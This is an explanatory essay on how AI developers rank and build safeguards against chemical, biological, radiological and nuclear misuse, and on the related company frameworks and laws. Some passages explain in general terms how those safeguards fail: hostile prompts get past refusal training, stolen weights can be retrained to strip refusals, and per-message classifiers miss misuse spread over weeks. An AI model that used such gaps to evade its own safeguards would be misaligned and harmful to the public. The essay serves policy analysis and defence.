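# The order in which AI developers build safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

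## The four weapon categories and the safeguards developers use

Governments and armed forces have long grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together, and companies that build large AI models now do the same. A model that can explain university chemistry or help plan a laboratory experiment might also help someone build such a weapon. The larger developers therefore publish safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks a company tracks and what it will do about them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

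Frameworks often treat the four categories together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers them all in a single sentence, on the risk of a model "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) groups them because any of the four could let people with few resources cause severe, widespread and irreversible harm. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its reasoning is a sensible basis for writing one policy, but it gives engineers little help in designing safeguards, because the weapons differ in almost every way that matters for that work.

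### What separates the categories

In rough terms, with biology split in two for reasons given below, the differences look like this:

| Category | Reach of the harm | Main obstacle for an attacker | State of the knowledge | Overlap with ordinary science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmissible biological agents | Far beyond the first victims, possibly a pandemic | Laboratory skill, with materials a shrinking obstacle | Mostly public | Very large: medicine, vaccines |
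| Other biological agents and toxins | People directly exposed | Laboratory skill and production | Mostly public | Large: medicine, biology |
| Chemical | People near the release | Ingredients, equipment, safe handling | Mostly public | Large: drugs, industry, farming |
| Radiological | The contaminated area | Radioactive material, or access to a nuclear site | Science public, site security restricted | Moderate: medicine, energy |
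| Nuclear | A whole city from one device | Weapon-usable material | Partly classified | Moderate: physics, energy |

An infectious virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker meant to hit. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives this as its first reason for worrying about biology in particular. But many biological agents do not pass from person to person, and toxins (poisons that living things produce) never do. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, calls these agents "self-limited". They can hurt large groups, but the harm does not keep spreading by itself. So a toxin is closer to a chemical weapon than to a pandemic virus, even though it counts as biological.

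A nuclear weapon destroys through a nuclear explosion, whereas a radiological weapon does its damage by scattering radioactive material that contaminates an area. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) held workshops with nuclear security experts. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) lists the two outcomes those experts thought worst. One is the theft of material that somebody could use in a nuclear device. The other is sabotage of a nuclear facility that causes a massive release of radiation, which does radiological harm without anybody building a weapon.

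For nuclear weapons, the same experts saw access to high-quality material as the main bottleneck, ahead of hazardous knowledge. Guards, barriers and layered security systems protect that material, and a chatbot does not remove them. The workshops deliberately excluded weapon design because studying it would have required classified information. Their conclusion therefore applies to theft and sabotage, and much less to how a model could help a group that already had the material.

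For biological weapons, by contrast, Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and ordinary laboratory equipment have weakened the material barriers that used to act as a passive defence. This leaves know-how as the main remaining barrier, and a language model can supply it. Physical obstacles still exist, however. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), which covers a report by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes laboratory access as "still a hurdle" but adds that cloud labs, which customers operate remotely, could allow someone to develop weapon components unnoticed. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* likewise calls physical access a barrier but not an absolute one. Chemical weapons probably fall between biological and nuclear weapons in how much material barriers limit them. Much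 of the knowledge is in textbooks, but export controls and the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict some of the ingredients.

Secrecy determines who can write a developer's tests. A company can hire virologists and chemists, and much of what they know is in journals the model was trained on. Nuclear secrets are harder to test for because they are classified. For the radiological and nuclear part of its *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI had nine specialists question a version of the model that had no refusal training. They worked without classified information, which limited what they could assess, and OpenAI acknowledged that a full assessment would need the US Department of Energy.

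Because dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary science, safeguards that block too much hurt doctors and students. In the standard example, from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), knowledge of pathogens helps a model assist with vaccine development but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. The Forum also found it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself, apart from a threat to particular infrastructure. A worrying request might concern building layouts or staff and contain no nuclear physics.

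### Uplift

Developers measure a model's danger by its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. A model that provides alarming information a search engine would have found in a minute gives almost no uplift.

Suppose that 100 people without specialist training attempt a difficult laboratory task using only the internet, and 5 succeed. Another 100 similar people can also use the model, and 15 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a threefold increase. If 60 had succeeded without the model and 62 with it, the uplift would be only 2 percentage points, even if the model's answers sounded expert.

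A model that provides weapons knowledge adds less to the chance of success when the materials are hard to get. In an invented example, a project requires both knowledge and materials, and a model raises the chance of having the knowledge from 20% to 60%. If half of those who try can get the materials, overall success rises from 10% to 30%. If only one in a hundred can, it rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. The chance of success triples in both cases, but the gain in percentage points is fifty times smaller in the second. This is roughly why a model developer might worry less about nuclear weapons than about biological ones. The example leaves out how much damage each success would do, and it assumes that the model doesn't help with getting the materials.

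Anthropic used the same design in real trials, giving participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the control group and made far fewer critical errors. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, found no statistically significant difference.

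Even with a written plan, the laboratory work is still hard. Anthropic also ran a pilot in 2024 in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no evidence of uplift, but that is hardly reassuring, because everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. The pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to settle much, though the results hint that unwritten laboratory skill may be less of a barrier than many people had assumed.

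It also matters who receives the help. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, separates two worries that OpenAI raised about its ChatGPT Agent: that it could teach beginners to make or use dangerous biological materials, and that it could make experts faster. The debate is no longer largely about beginners. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. Its assessment of the newer Mythos 5.1 is about whether the model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up.

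### The safeguards, in the order they act

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse of a model harder. The earliest one is filtering the training data, which developers do before the model exists. They use keyword lists and automated classifiers to find and remove documents on weapons development, because a model cannot easily repeat what it never read. The Frontier Model Forum warns that filtering everything dangerous would also remove a lot of useful science, and that a model may still work out a dangerous answer by combining harmless sources. A user can also supply the missing knowledge later. Researchers are still studying how well filtering works.

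Refusal training comes next. The developer shows the model examples of requests it should decline, then rewards it for answers preferred by human raters or by another AI system working from written principles. This changes how the model behaves but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Hostile prompts sometimes get past it, and further training can undo it. Too much refusal training also makes a model decline ordinary medical questions.

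Once the model is in use, developers can check conversations with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that label the model's inputs and outputs as harmful or benign and may block the harmful ones. The easiest classifier to set up is an existing language model with a written instruction, but running it on every message takes more computing power and adds delay. A purpose-trained classifier takes longer to build but usually runs faster. Anthropic trains its own on synthetic examples that it generates from a written set of rules. A third option is the linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it produces an answer. Probes take little computing power to run, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model, and they can miss unfamiliar cases. A stricter setting on any classifier catches more misuse but also wrongly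 flags more legitimate conversations (false positives).

Some misuse only becomes visible over time. NTI cites OpenAI's research that turning a biological agent into a weapon would probably take repeated questions over weeks or months, a pattern that a classifier checking one exchange at a time cannot detect. So developers also keep records, look for suspicious patterns across a user's history, and send difficult cases to human reviewers. Reviewers are better than software at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow, and users may reasonably object to strangers reading their conversations.

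Access checks control who can use which version of a model. A developer might verify identities, block users in sanctioned countries, or release a new model to a small group before opening it up. The developer can also loosen other safeguards for users who pass the checks, for instance by giving verified vaccine researchers a version that discusses pathogens more freely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists the drawbacks: stolen identities can defeat the checks, and honest users face friction or lose their anonymity.

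The last safeguard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's classifiers, monitoring and access checks. The stolen model keeps its refusal training, but the thief can remove it with further training. Data filtering remains the most effective safeguard after a theft, until someone trains the model on the data the developer left out.

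### Which safeguards cover all four categories

Protecting the model's weights is the only measure on this list that works for all four categories without adaptation, because server security doesn't depend on what a thief wants the model for. Identity checks and record-keeping need little adaptation. A company can use the same systems to verify customers and link suspicious conversations for all four, but someone must still decide what a legitimate chemist should be able to ask and what a worrying pattern looks like in radiology.

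Developers can use the techniques of data filtering, refusal training and classifiers across weapon categories, but the specialist content does not carry over. The Frontier Model Forum lists each general method beside its biological form, which requires specialist work to decide which protocols to filter out, which requests to refuse and which procedures a classifier should screen for. Those decisions are of little use for a classifier that covers chemical weapons. A developer that leaves a category out of its data filter also cannot properly add it later without retraining the model, whereas a classifier can be added to a finished model.

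It is not even settled how AI developers and the nuclear security community should divide the work of reducing nuclear risks. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites may make more sense than concentrating on the models. VCDNP's *Frontier AI*, which came out of the same workshops, concludes that responsibility for reducing the risks will fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community.

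Each new category therefore requires additional work. Specialists have to define what counts as harmful, but few people know enough about weapons to do that, and in the nuclear case many of them cannot share what they know. Someone also has to write test questions, along with a large set of innocent ones from the same field to measure false positives. Once the classifiers are running, their errors and checks add up. If four separate classifiers each wrongly flagged a different 0.5% of legitimate conversations, together they would flag 2%, and every message would pass through four checks.

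OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* expects that safeguarding stronger models "will require more planning and coordination". The company has already ranked its own work. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places nuclear and radiological risks in a research category, for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests. Pannu and colleagues also favor setting priorities within biology. Because testing a model for every possible accident or misdeed would be a huge task, they want evaluators to begin with the capabilities that could lead to a pandemic. Developers have to choose an order because waiting until they could cover all four categories properly would leave all four uncovered in the meantime.

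## What voluntary commitments and laws ask for in each category

Six texts matter most for companies working in the United States and Europe, but none of them ranks the four weapon categories, and they don't all name the same ones. They therefore don't settle which safeguards a developer should build first. Three are voluntary: the commitments that companies made at the White House in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The others are the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act.

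### The voluntary commitments

In the 2023 commitments, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking them as an adversary would. The testers were to look closely at several listed risks, which included biological, chemical and radiological ones but not nuclear weapons. The promise was mainly about finding dangers, and it left each company to decide what to do about a bad result. No outside body was responsible for checking that the testing took place.

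In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to define in advance the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, to publish a framework explaining how they would stay below it, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. As written, this is the strongest promise of the three. But the text doesn't mention any of the four weapon categories, and each company sets its own limits, so a framework that covered only biology could arguably satisfy it. Checking compliance again depends mostly on what the companies publish.

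The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the 2026 Accord with President Trump. Under its wording, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". "Areas like" introduces examples, so the accord doesn't exclude radiological and nuclear threats, but the signatories promised nothing specific about them.

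The Accord provides for more checking than the earlier promises did. Each company is to have an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and a board committee that receives reports from both. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the arrangement as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly to work out standards, and they acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

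Auditors are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". If a company has built a classifier for biological questions but none for radiological ones, an auditor can find the biological classifier excellent. The auditor may never notice that the radiological one is missing unless they also ask which controls the company ought to have.

### The laws and the European Code

Companies choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, but the duties it spells out come from the EU's AI Act, which binds them either way. The Code's safety chapter lists CBRN as a single risk that signatories must assess, alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must reduce the risks they find to an acceptable level and report to the European Commission's AI Office. Signatories are also expected to have outside evaluators test their models, with some exceptions.

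California's law covers catastrophic risks, including those from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also names all four types of weapon. Both laws place their main duties on the largest developers. According to Anthropic (2026), the two state laws and the European Code have begun to require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, much as several companies were already doing voluntarily.

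California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives a voluntary policy some legal force. This may make companies more careful about what they write down, because the state attorney general can ask about a promise to build a nuclear classifier by a certain date, while a statement about continuing research is much harder to break.

| Text | Categories named | What developers have agreed or are required to do | Who checks |
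|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Biological, chemical, radiological | Red-team models and publish reports on their capabilities and limits | Outside red-teamers; no supervising body |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None | Set risk limits, publish a framework, hold back models that exceed the limits | Mostly the public, from company reports |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Biological, chemical (as examples) | Monitor models in training and deployment, and fix problems | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee |
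| EU Code, safety chapter | All four, as one risk | Assess risks and reduce them to an acceptable level | AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's Act | All four | Publish and follow a framework, report serious incidents | State officials; attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | All four | Publish and follow a framework, report serious incidents | State officials; attorney general can seek penalties |

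A company that has signed every voluntary commitment and falls under all three legal texts has the most obligations on biological and chemical weapons. It has promised to test and monitor for both, and it also has legal duties. For radiological weapons, it has legal duties and the 2023 promise to test. Only the legal texts mention nuclear weapons by name. This pattern matches the order in which developers have worked, but it is weak evidence that the order is right, because the companies helped shape the promises.

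The legal texts also cover smaller disasters than some company policies do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, OpenAI lowers the threshold to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A chemical release that killed 200 people would far exceed the legal threshold but fall well short of the company's own. The same could be true of a radiological attack. The difference matters less for a pandemic virus, which would easily exceed both thresholds. So a company that sets priorities by its own definition will probably give chemical and radiological weapons less attention than one that starts from the law.

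OpenAI has treated the law as leaving the order to the developer. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats and tests biology first. It grades CBRN capabilities in three tiers and defines the two higher ones only in terms of biological and chemical threats. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it offers further research and discussions with national security officials. This reading of the law is plausible because the texts call for proportionate risk management and contain no timetable by category. But it is one company's reading of its own duties, and a regulator could decide that a category named in the law needs more than research.

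### How a rival's choices weaken a promise

A company's safeguards prevent less misuse when attackers can turn to another company's model. Suppose that 100 people want a model's help with a biological weapon, and that the developer's safeguards stop 95 of them. If there is no other capable model, only 5 get help. But if a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only one in five, and the 95 people who were turned away try it, 76 of them get help, bringing the total to 81.

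If the first developer then relaxes its safeguards so that they stop only 60 people, the total rises from 81 to 88. Without the rival, the same change would have raised it from 5 to 40. Strict safeguards still do some good in the first case, but much less, and the developer pays the full price in computing power and in annoyed biologists. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that everyone who is turned away tries again.)

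OpenAI put this reasoning into its 2025 framework as a clause on marginal risk, meaning the risk a company adds to what already exists. The clause applies if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
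- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. The condition does prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company. But if one developer has very weak safeguards, several companies with similar clauses could all lower theirs to just above that level, and each could still truthfully claim to be safer than the worst. Each might also find that its own change added little risk, since the others had already lowered their safeguards.

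The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition. Without it, outsiders would struggle to notice if a company loosened a classifier. The condition about overall risk is harder to rely on, because OpenAI judges this itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides.

Rivals' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the advisory group assesses whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not attach the three conditions to that ordinary review, and outsiders can't easily know how much weight the group gives to rivals in it.

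OpenAI may adjust safeguards "in that capability area", and it tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one area. Taken literally, this wording could justify weaker safeguards against both biological and chemical misuse when a rival fails to protect only against chemical misuse. The condition on overall risk should prevent that, but tracking the two categories separately would have been a simpler way to do so.

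Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", and that the new policy allowed it to release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts were split on the change. Some praised OpenAI for publishing an updated framework at all, which it had no legal duty to do at the time.

### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

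Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dates from September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if its models gained certain capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

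Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer contains that language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments include keeping at least its existing ASL-3 protections (classifiers, access controls and security for the model's weights) on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. The industry-wide recommendations include much stronger security, enough to stop a state from stealing the weights.

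In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the revised policy no longer includes radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic did not explain the change, but they suggest that the company may now think these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. The policy still covers chemical and biological risks, which it now divides by whether the weapon is a known type or a new one. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, so the change to the RSP does not remove any duty it has under laws that name all four categories.

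Anthropic gives several reasons for the wider change. One is that it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. The uncertain evidence made it difficult to argue for action, and political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

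Another reason is cost. Anthropic found it could afford to introduce ASL-3 safeguards alone, but it doubts it could do the same for later levels. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic argues that if it stopped to wait for such measures while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave it a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

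Williams and Freund accept much of this but see drawbacks. The pledge had made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and governments would have taken an actual pause as a sign that something was seriously wrong. Reporting high risk while still selling the model is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now weaken them without offering anything in return. And if the problem is that no company can act alone, then by Anthropic's own logic it should be pushing harder for regulation.

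However, the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because even the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. A later version extended this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Critics complain that the company let people believe the pledge was firmer, and the complaint seems fair.

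The biggest change is the starting point. Anthropic's old policy began with a high standard that it could lower if others fell short, while the new one begins with a lower standard that it raises if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, provided the cost is similar. This promise works in the opposite direction to OpenAI's clause, but it has no effect unless a competitor adopts more effective safeguards first.

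In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on its overall level of risk every three to six months. If it uses comparisons with rivals to justify a decision to go ahead, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report. Williams and Freund came to view the revision more favourably after studying it, because they thought honest limits were better than promises a company would not keep. But Anthropic still sets the goals, judges its own progress and in most cases decides what to leave out of the public version. The reports need outside review only in narrow circumstances.

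The OpenAI clause and the new RSP are in tension with the Seoul commitments, which both companies joined. Under those commitments, a company should not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its limits, with no exception for careless rivals. But companies set their own limits, so either could argue that a model that adds little to existing risk is still within them.

### Changes up to December 2026

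OpenAI's commitments have been under revision since the summer. In its 2025 framework, the company said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest level in each category. On 7 August 2026, it determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. OpenAI had therefore not finished the update when it first had to treat a model as Critical.

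This concerned hacking, but the framework gives the same instruction for biological and chemical weapons: if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until suitable safeguards have been specified. The Astra case indicates how OpenAI interprets such an instruction. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped many other Astra workloads until they met new security requirements. Some training and testing of Astra continued where those requirements were already met. The slowdown was substantial, but somewhat less than a plain reading of "halt" would suggest.

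OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Both companies describe the resulting competitive pressure: a developer without such monitoring can use that computing power to build better models.

By early December 2026 OpenAI did not appear to have published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, so the 2025 version remains the best guide to what the company has promised, including the marginal-risk clause. When OpenAI (2026) published its document for regulators in May, it said the framework remained the foundation of its approach. It was still using the old scheme on 30 October, when it released a biology model for approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model "High" in the joint biological and chemical category,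 one level below Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a description of its safety process from 18 November, mentions new steps such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to proceed.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both since asked for rules that would bind their competitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, the proposal would require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing successive capability thresholds. The article also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation on risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, which partly answers the criticism that his company should lobby harder. Anthropic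 has also delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, nine months after it dropped the pledge to pause.

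## Choosing which category to protect first

The laws and voluntary promises don't rank the four weapon categories, so each developer has to choose its own order. OpenAI has published one of the clearest methods. It works out how a model could lead to severe harm in a field, then checks that risk against five criteria. If the risk meets all five, the field becomes a tracked category, and OpenAI tests its major new models for it and prepares safeguards in advance. A field that falls short but could still contribute to severe harm may become a research category, where OpenAI studies the danger and tries to develop better tests.

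This method sorts risks into two groups but doesn't determine how much a developer should spend on each. A developer with a limited budget also has to compare how much harm each safeguard would prevent for its cost. OpenAI has published only a simple ranking of the weapons it tracks. It tests biology ahead of chemistry because biological weapons could do more damage.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a risk if it is:

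1. Plausible: someone can trace a chain of causes from the AI model to severe harm.
2. Measurable: the company can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible scenario ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or in hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Net new: the same kind of attacker could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools and no frontier AI.
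5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a practical way to undo it.

For the fourth criterion, OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of existing tools. An early date matters because chatbots keep improving. If OpenAI compared each new model with last year's, each might seem to add only a little danger, even as the total grew.

The second criterion depends on the state of testing, so a severe risk can fail it because nobody at the company knows how to test for it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the criteria, describes tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". A category can therefore be left off the list because the company has done little work on it, which is a poor reason to keep doing little.

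OpenAI says that an earlier Meta framework partly informed its criteria. The current version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has four very similar criteria and leaves out "measurable". However, Meta counts a risk as plausible only if it can define a scenario to simulate, which has much the same effect as requiring the risk to be measurable.

OpenAI has not published a judgment on every criterion for every weapon. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one category, which must meet all five criteria under OpenAI's own rule. In the table, "stated" means that OpenAI has published the judgment, and "inferred" means that OpenAI has not made the judgment but it seems to follow from what is known about the weapon.

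| Criterion | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes (stated) | Yes (inferred) | Contamination yes, mass deaths doubtful (inferred) | Large physical barriers (stated), so a weak case (inferred) |
| Measurable | Yes (stated) | Yes, since companies can hire chemists (inferred) | Partly, since site security is secret (inferred) | Not fully, outside classified work (stated) |
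| Severe | Yes, possibly millions of deaths (stated) | Less than biological (stated); thousands of deaths only in the worst cases (inferred) | Much less than nuclear (stated); likelier to reach the limit in dollars than in deaths (inferred) | Much more than radiological (stated); clearly yes (inferred) |
| Net new | Yes (stated) | Partly (inferred) | Doubtful, since material is the main obstacle (inferred) | Doubtful, for the same reason (inferred) |
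| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, with few defences against a new agent (stated) | Yes, immediate (inferred) | Partly: people can leave, but cleaning up is slow (inferred) | Yes, immediate (inferred) |

Biology easily meets the criteria, but chemistry would have a weaker case alone. Chemical terrorism predates language models. The cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995, but it had money and trained chemists, so the risk would still count as net new if a model let two amateurs do the same. The severity criterion is harder for chemistry to meet, because most chemical attacks would kill far fewer than thousands of people. OpenAI tracks chemistry together with biology, so it doesn't have to decide whether chemistry would qualify by itself.

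Chemical weapons would easily meet the severity criterion under the lower legal threshold of more than 50 deaths. Nuclear weapons would meet it under any definition. Their problem is plausibility and measurement, which a lower death threshold doesn't affect.

### Why OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked all four types of weapon together. In April 2025, the company kept biological and chemical capabilities on the tracked list and moved nuclear and radiological ones to the research list. It also made AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own and removed persuasion from the framework.

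OpenAI accepted that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but argued that building a working weapon takes a lot more knowledge, much of it classified. The builder would also need fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that makes the explosion possible), specialised equipment and ballistics. Because the law restricts both the information and the equipment, OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

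OpenAI makes two arguments, and they lead to different responses. The physical barriers suggest that an attack is unlikely even if a model gives good advice, which would justify spending less on safeguards. The secrecy means OpenAI can't tell how good its model's advice is. That would justify finding somebody who can, and the company says it will consult US national security officials.

Neither argument fits radiological weapons very well. Someone scattering radioactive material doesn't need fissile material, ballistics or a secret design. OpenAI says its nuclear research also helps with radiological risks, and that it will prioritize nuclear research because nuclear weapons could do much more harm. This explains why radiological weapons rank below nuclear ones, but not why OpenAI couldn't test for them. A better reason would be that radiological attacks would rarely kill thousands of people.

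For each tracked category, OpenAI sets capability thresholds in advance and promises not to release a model that crosses one until it has adequate safeguards. It has no such thresholds for nuclear and radiological capabilities, which are a research category. If a model could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or develop or obtain a nuclear one undetected, OpenAI plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the government. For one other research category, models that can survive and copy themselves, the planned response is to start tracking it, but OpenAI makes no similar promise for nuclear weapons.

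A research category still gets some protection. OpenAI says it builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk questions about building nuclear weapons, and that it tests how well the models refuse these questions.

In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI repeated its reasons in almost the same words: classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment. Its models had improved a lot in the intervening year, but the physical part of the argument still holds because a better model doesn't make uranium easier to get. The part about secrecy is harder to judge, because a more capable model might work out more of what governments keep secret, and only someone with a security clearance could check whether it had.

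### Which categories other developers cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta set weapons thresholds in their own policies only for chemistry and biology, while several other developers name all four types of weapon. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats the four as a single area of risk. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) also names all four, as does Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's legal document. The original version of Amazon's framework, from February 2025, had one threshold for CBRN weapons as a whole.

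| Developer | Chemical and biological | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own policy | Tracked, with thresholds | Research only |
| OpenAI, legal document | Named, with all tiers | Named, but absent from the two higher tiers |
| Anthropic, own policy | Two thresholds | No threshold |
| Anthropic, legal document | Named | Named |
| Google DeepMind | Covered by shared CBRN thresholds | Covered by the same thresholds |
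| Meta | Three outcomes to prevent | Not among the three areas it covers |
| xAI | Named | Named |
| Microsoft | Named | Named |
| Amazon, 2025 version | Covered by one CBRN threshold | Covered by the same threshold |

A policy that names all four weapon types may not protect against all four. Google DeepMind's main threshold applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". A model could cross it by helping with any of the four, but the framework doesn't describe the scenarios behind the threshold. A company with a threshold like this could run nearly all its tests on biology and still truthfully say that its policy covers nuclear weapons.

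Meta covers less, but in more detail. It aims to prevent people with low or moderate skill from making known weapons of medium impact, skilled groups from making high-impact ones, and groups with extensive resources from developing biological weapons with new capabilities. An outsider can check whether Meta has a test for each of these aims, which would be much harder with a single CBRN threshold.

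Google DeepMind also introduced a lower threshold in April 2026, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". When a model reaches this threshold, the company must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, but only the higher threshold also requires a safety case. The lower threshold is especially useful for chemical and radiological weapons, since an attack with either could do terrible harm without reaching the scale that most company policies cover.

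### What became of Anthropic's nuclear and radiological thresholds

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its thresholds still referred to all four types that May. But the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no radiological or nuclear threshold. Its two weapons thresholds cover known and new chemical or biological weapons.

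Anthropic has revised the policy four times since the February rewrite. In its changelog, it describes the rewrite only as comprehensive and refers readers elsewhere for its reasoning. In later entries, it mentions adjusting the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, but it doesn't restore the missing categories or explain why it removed them.

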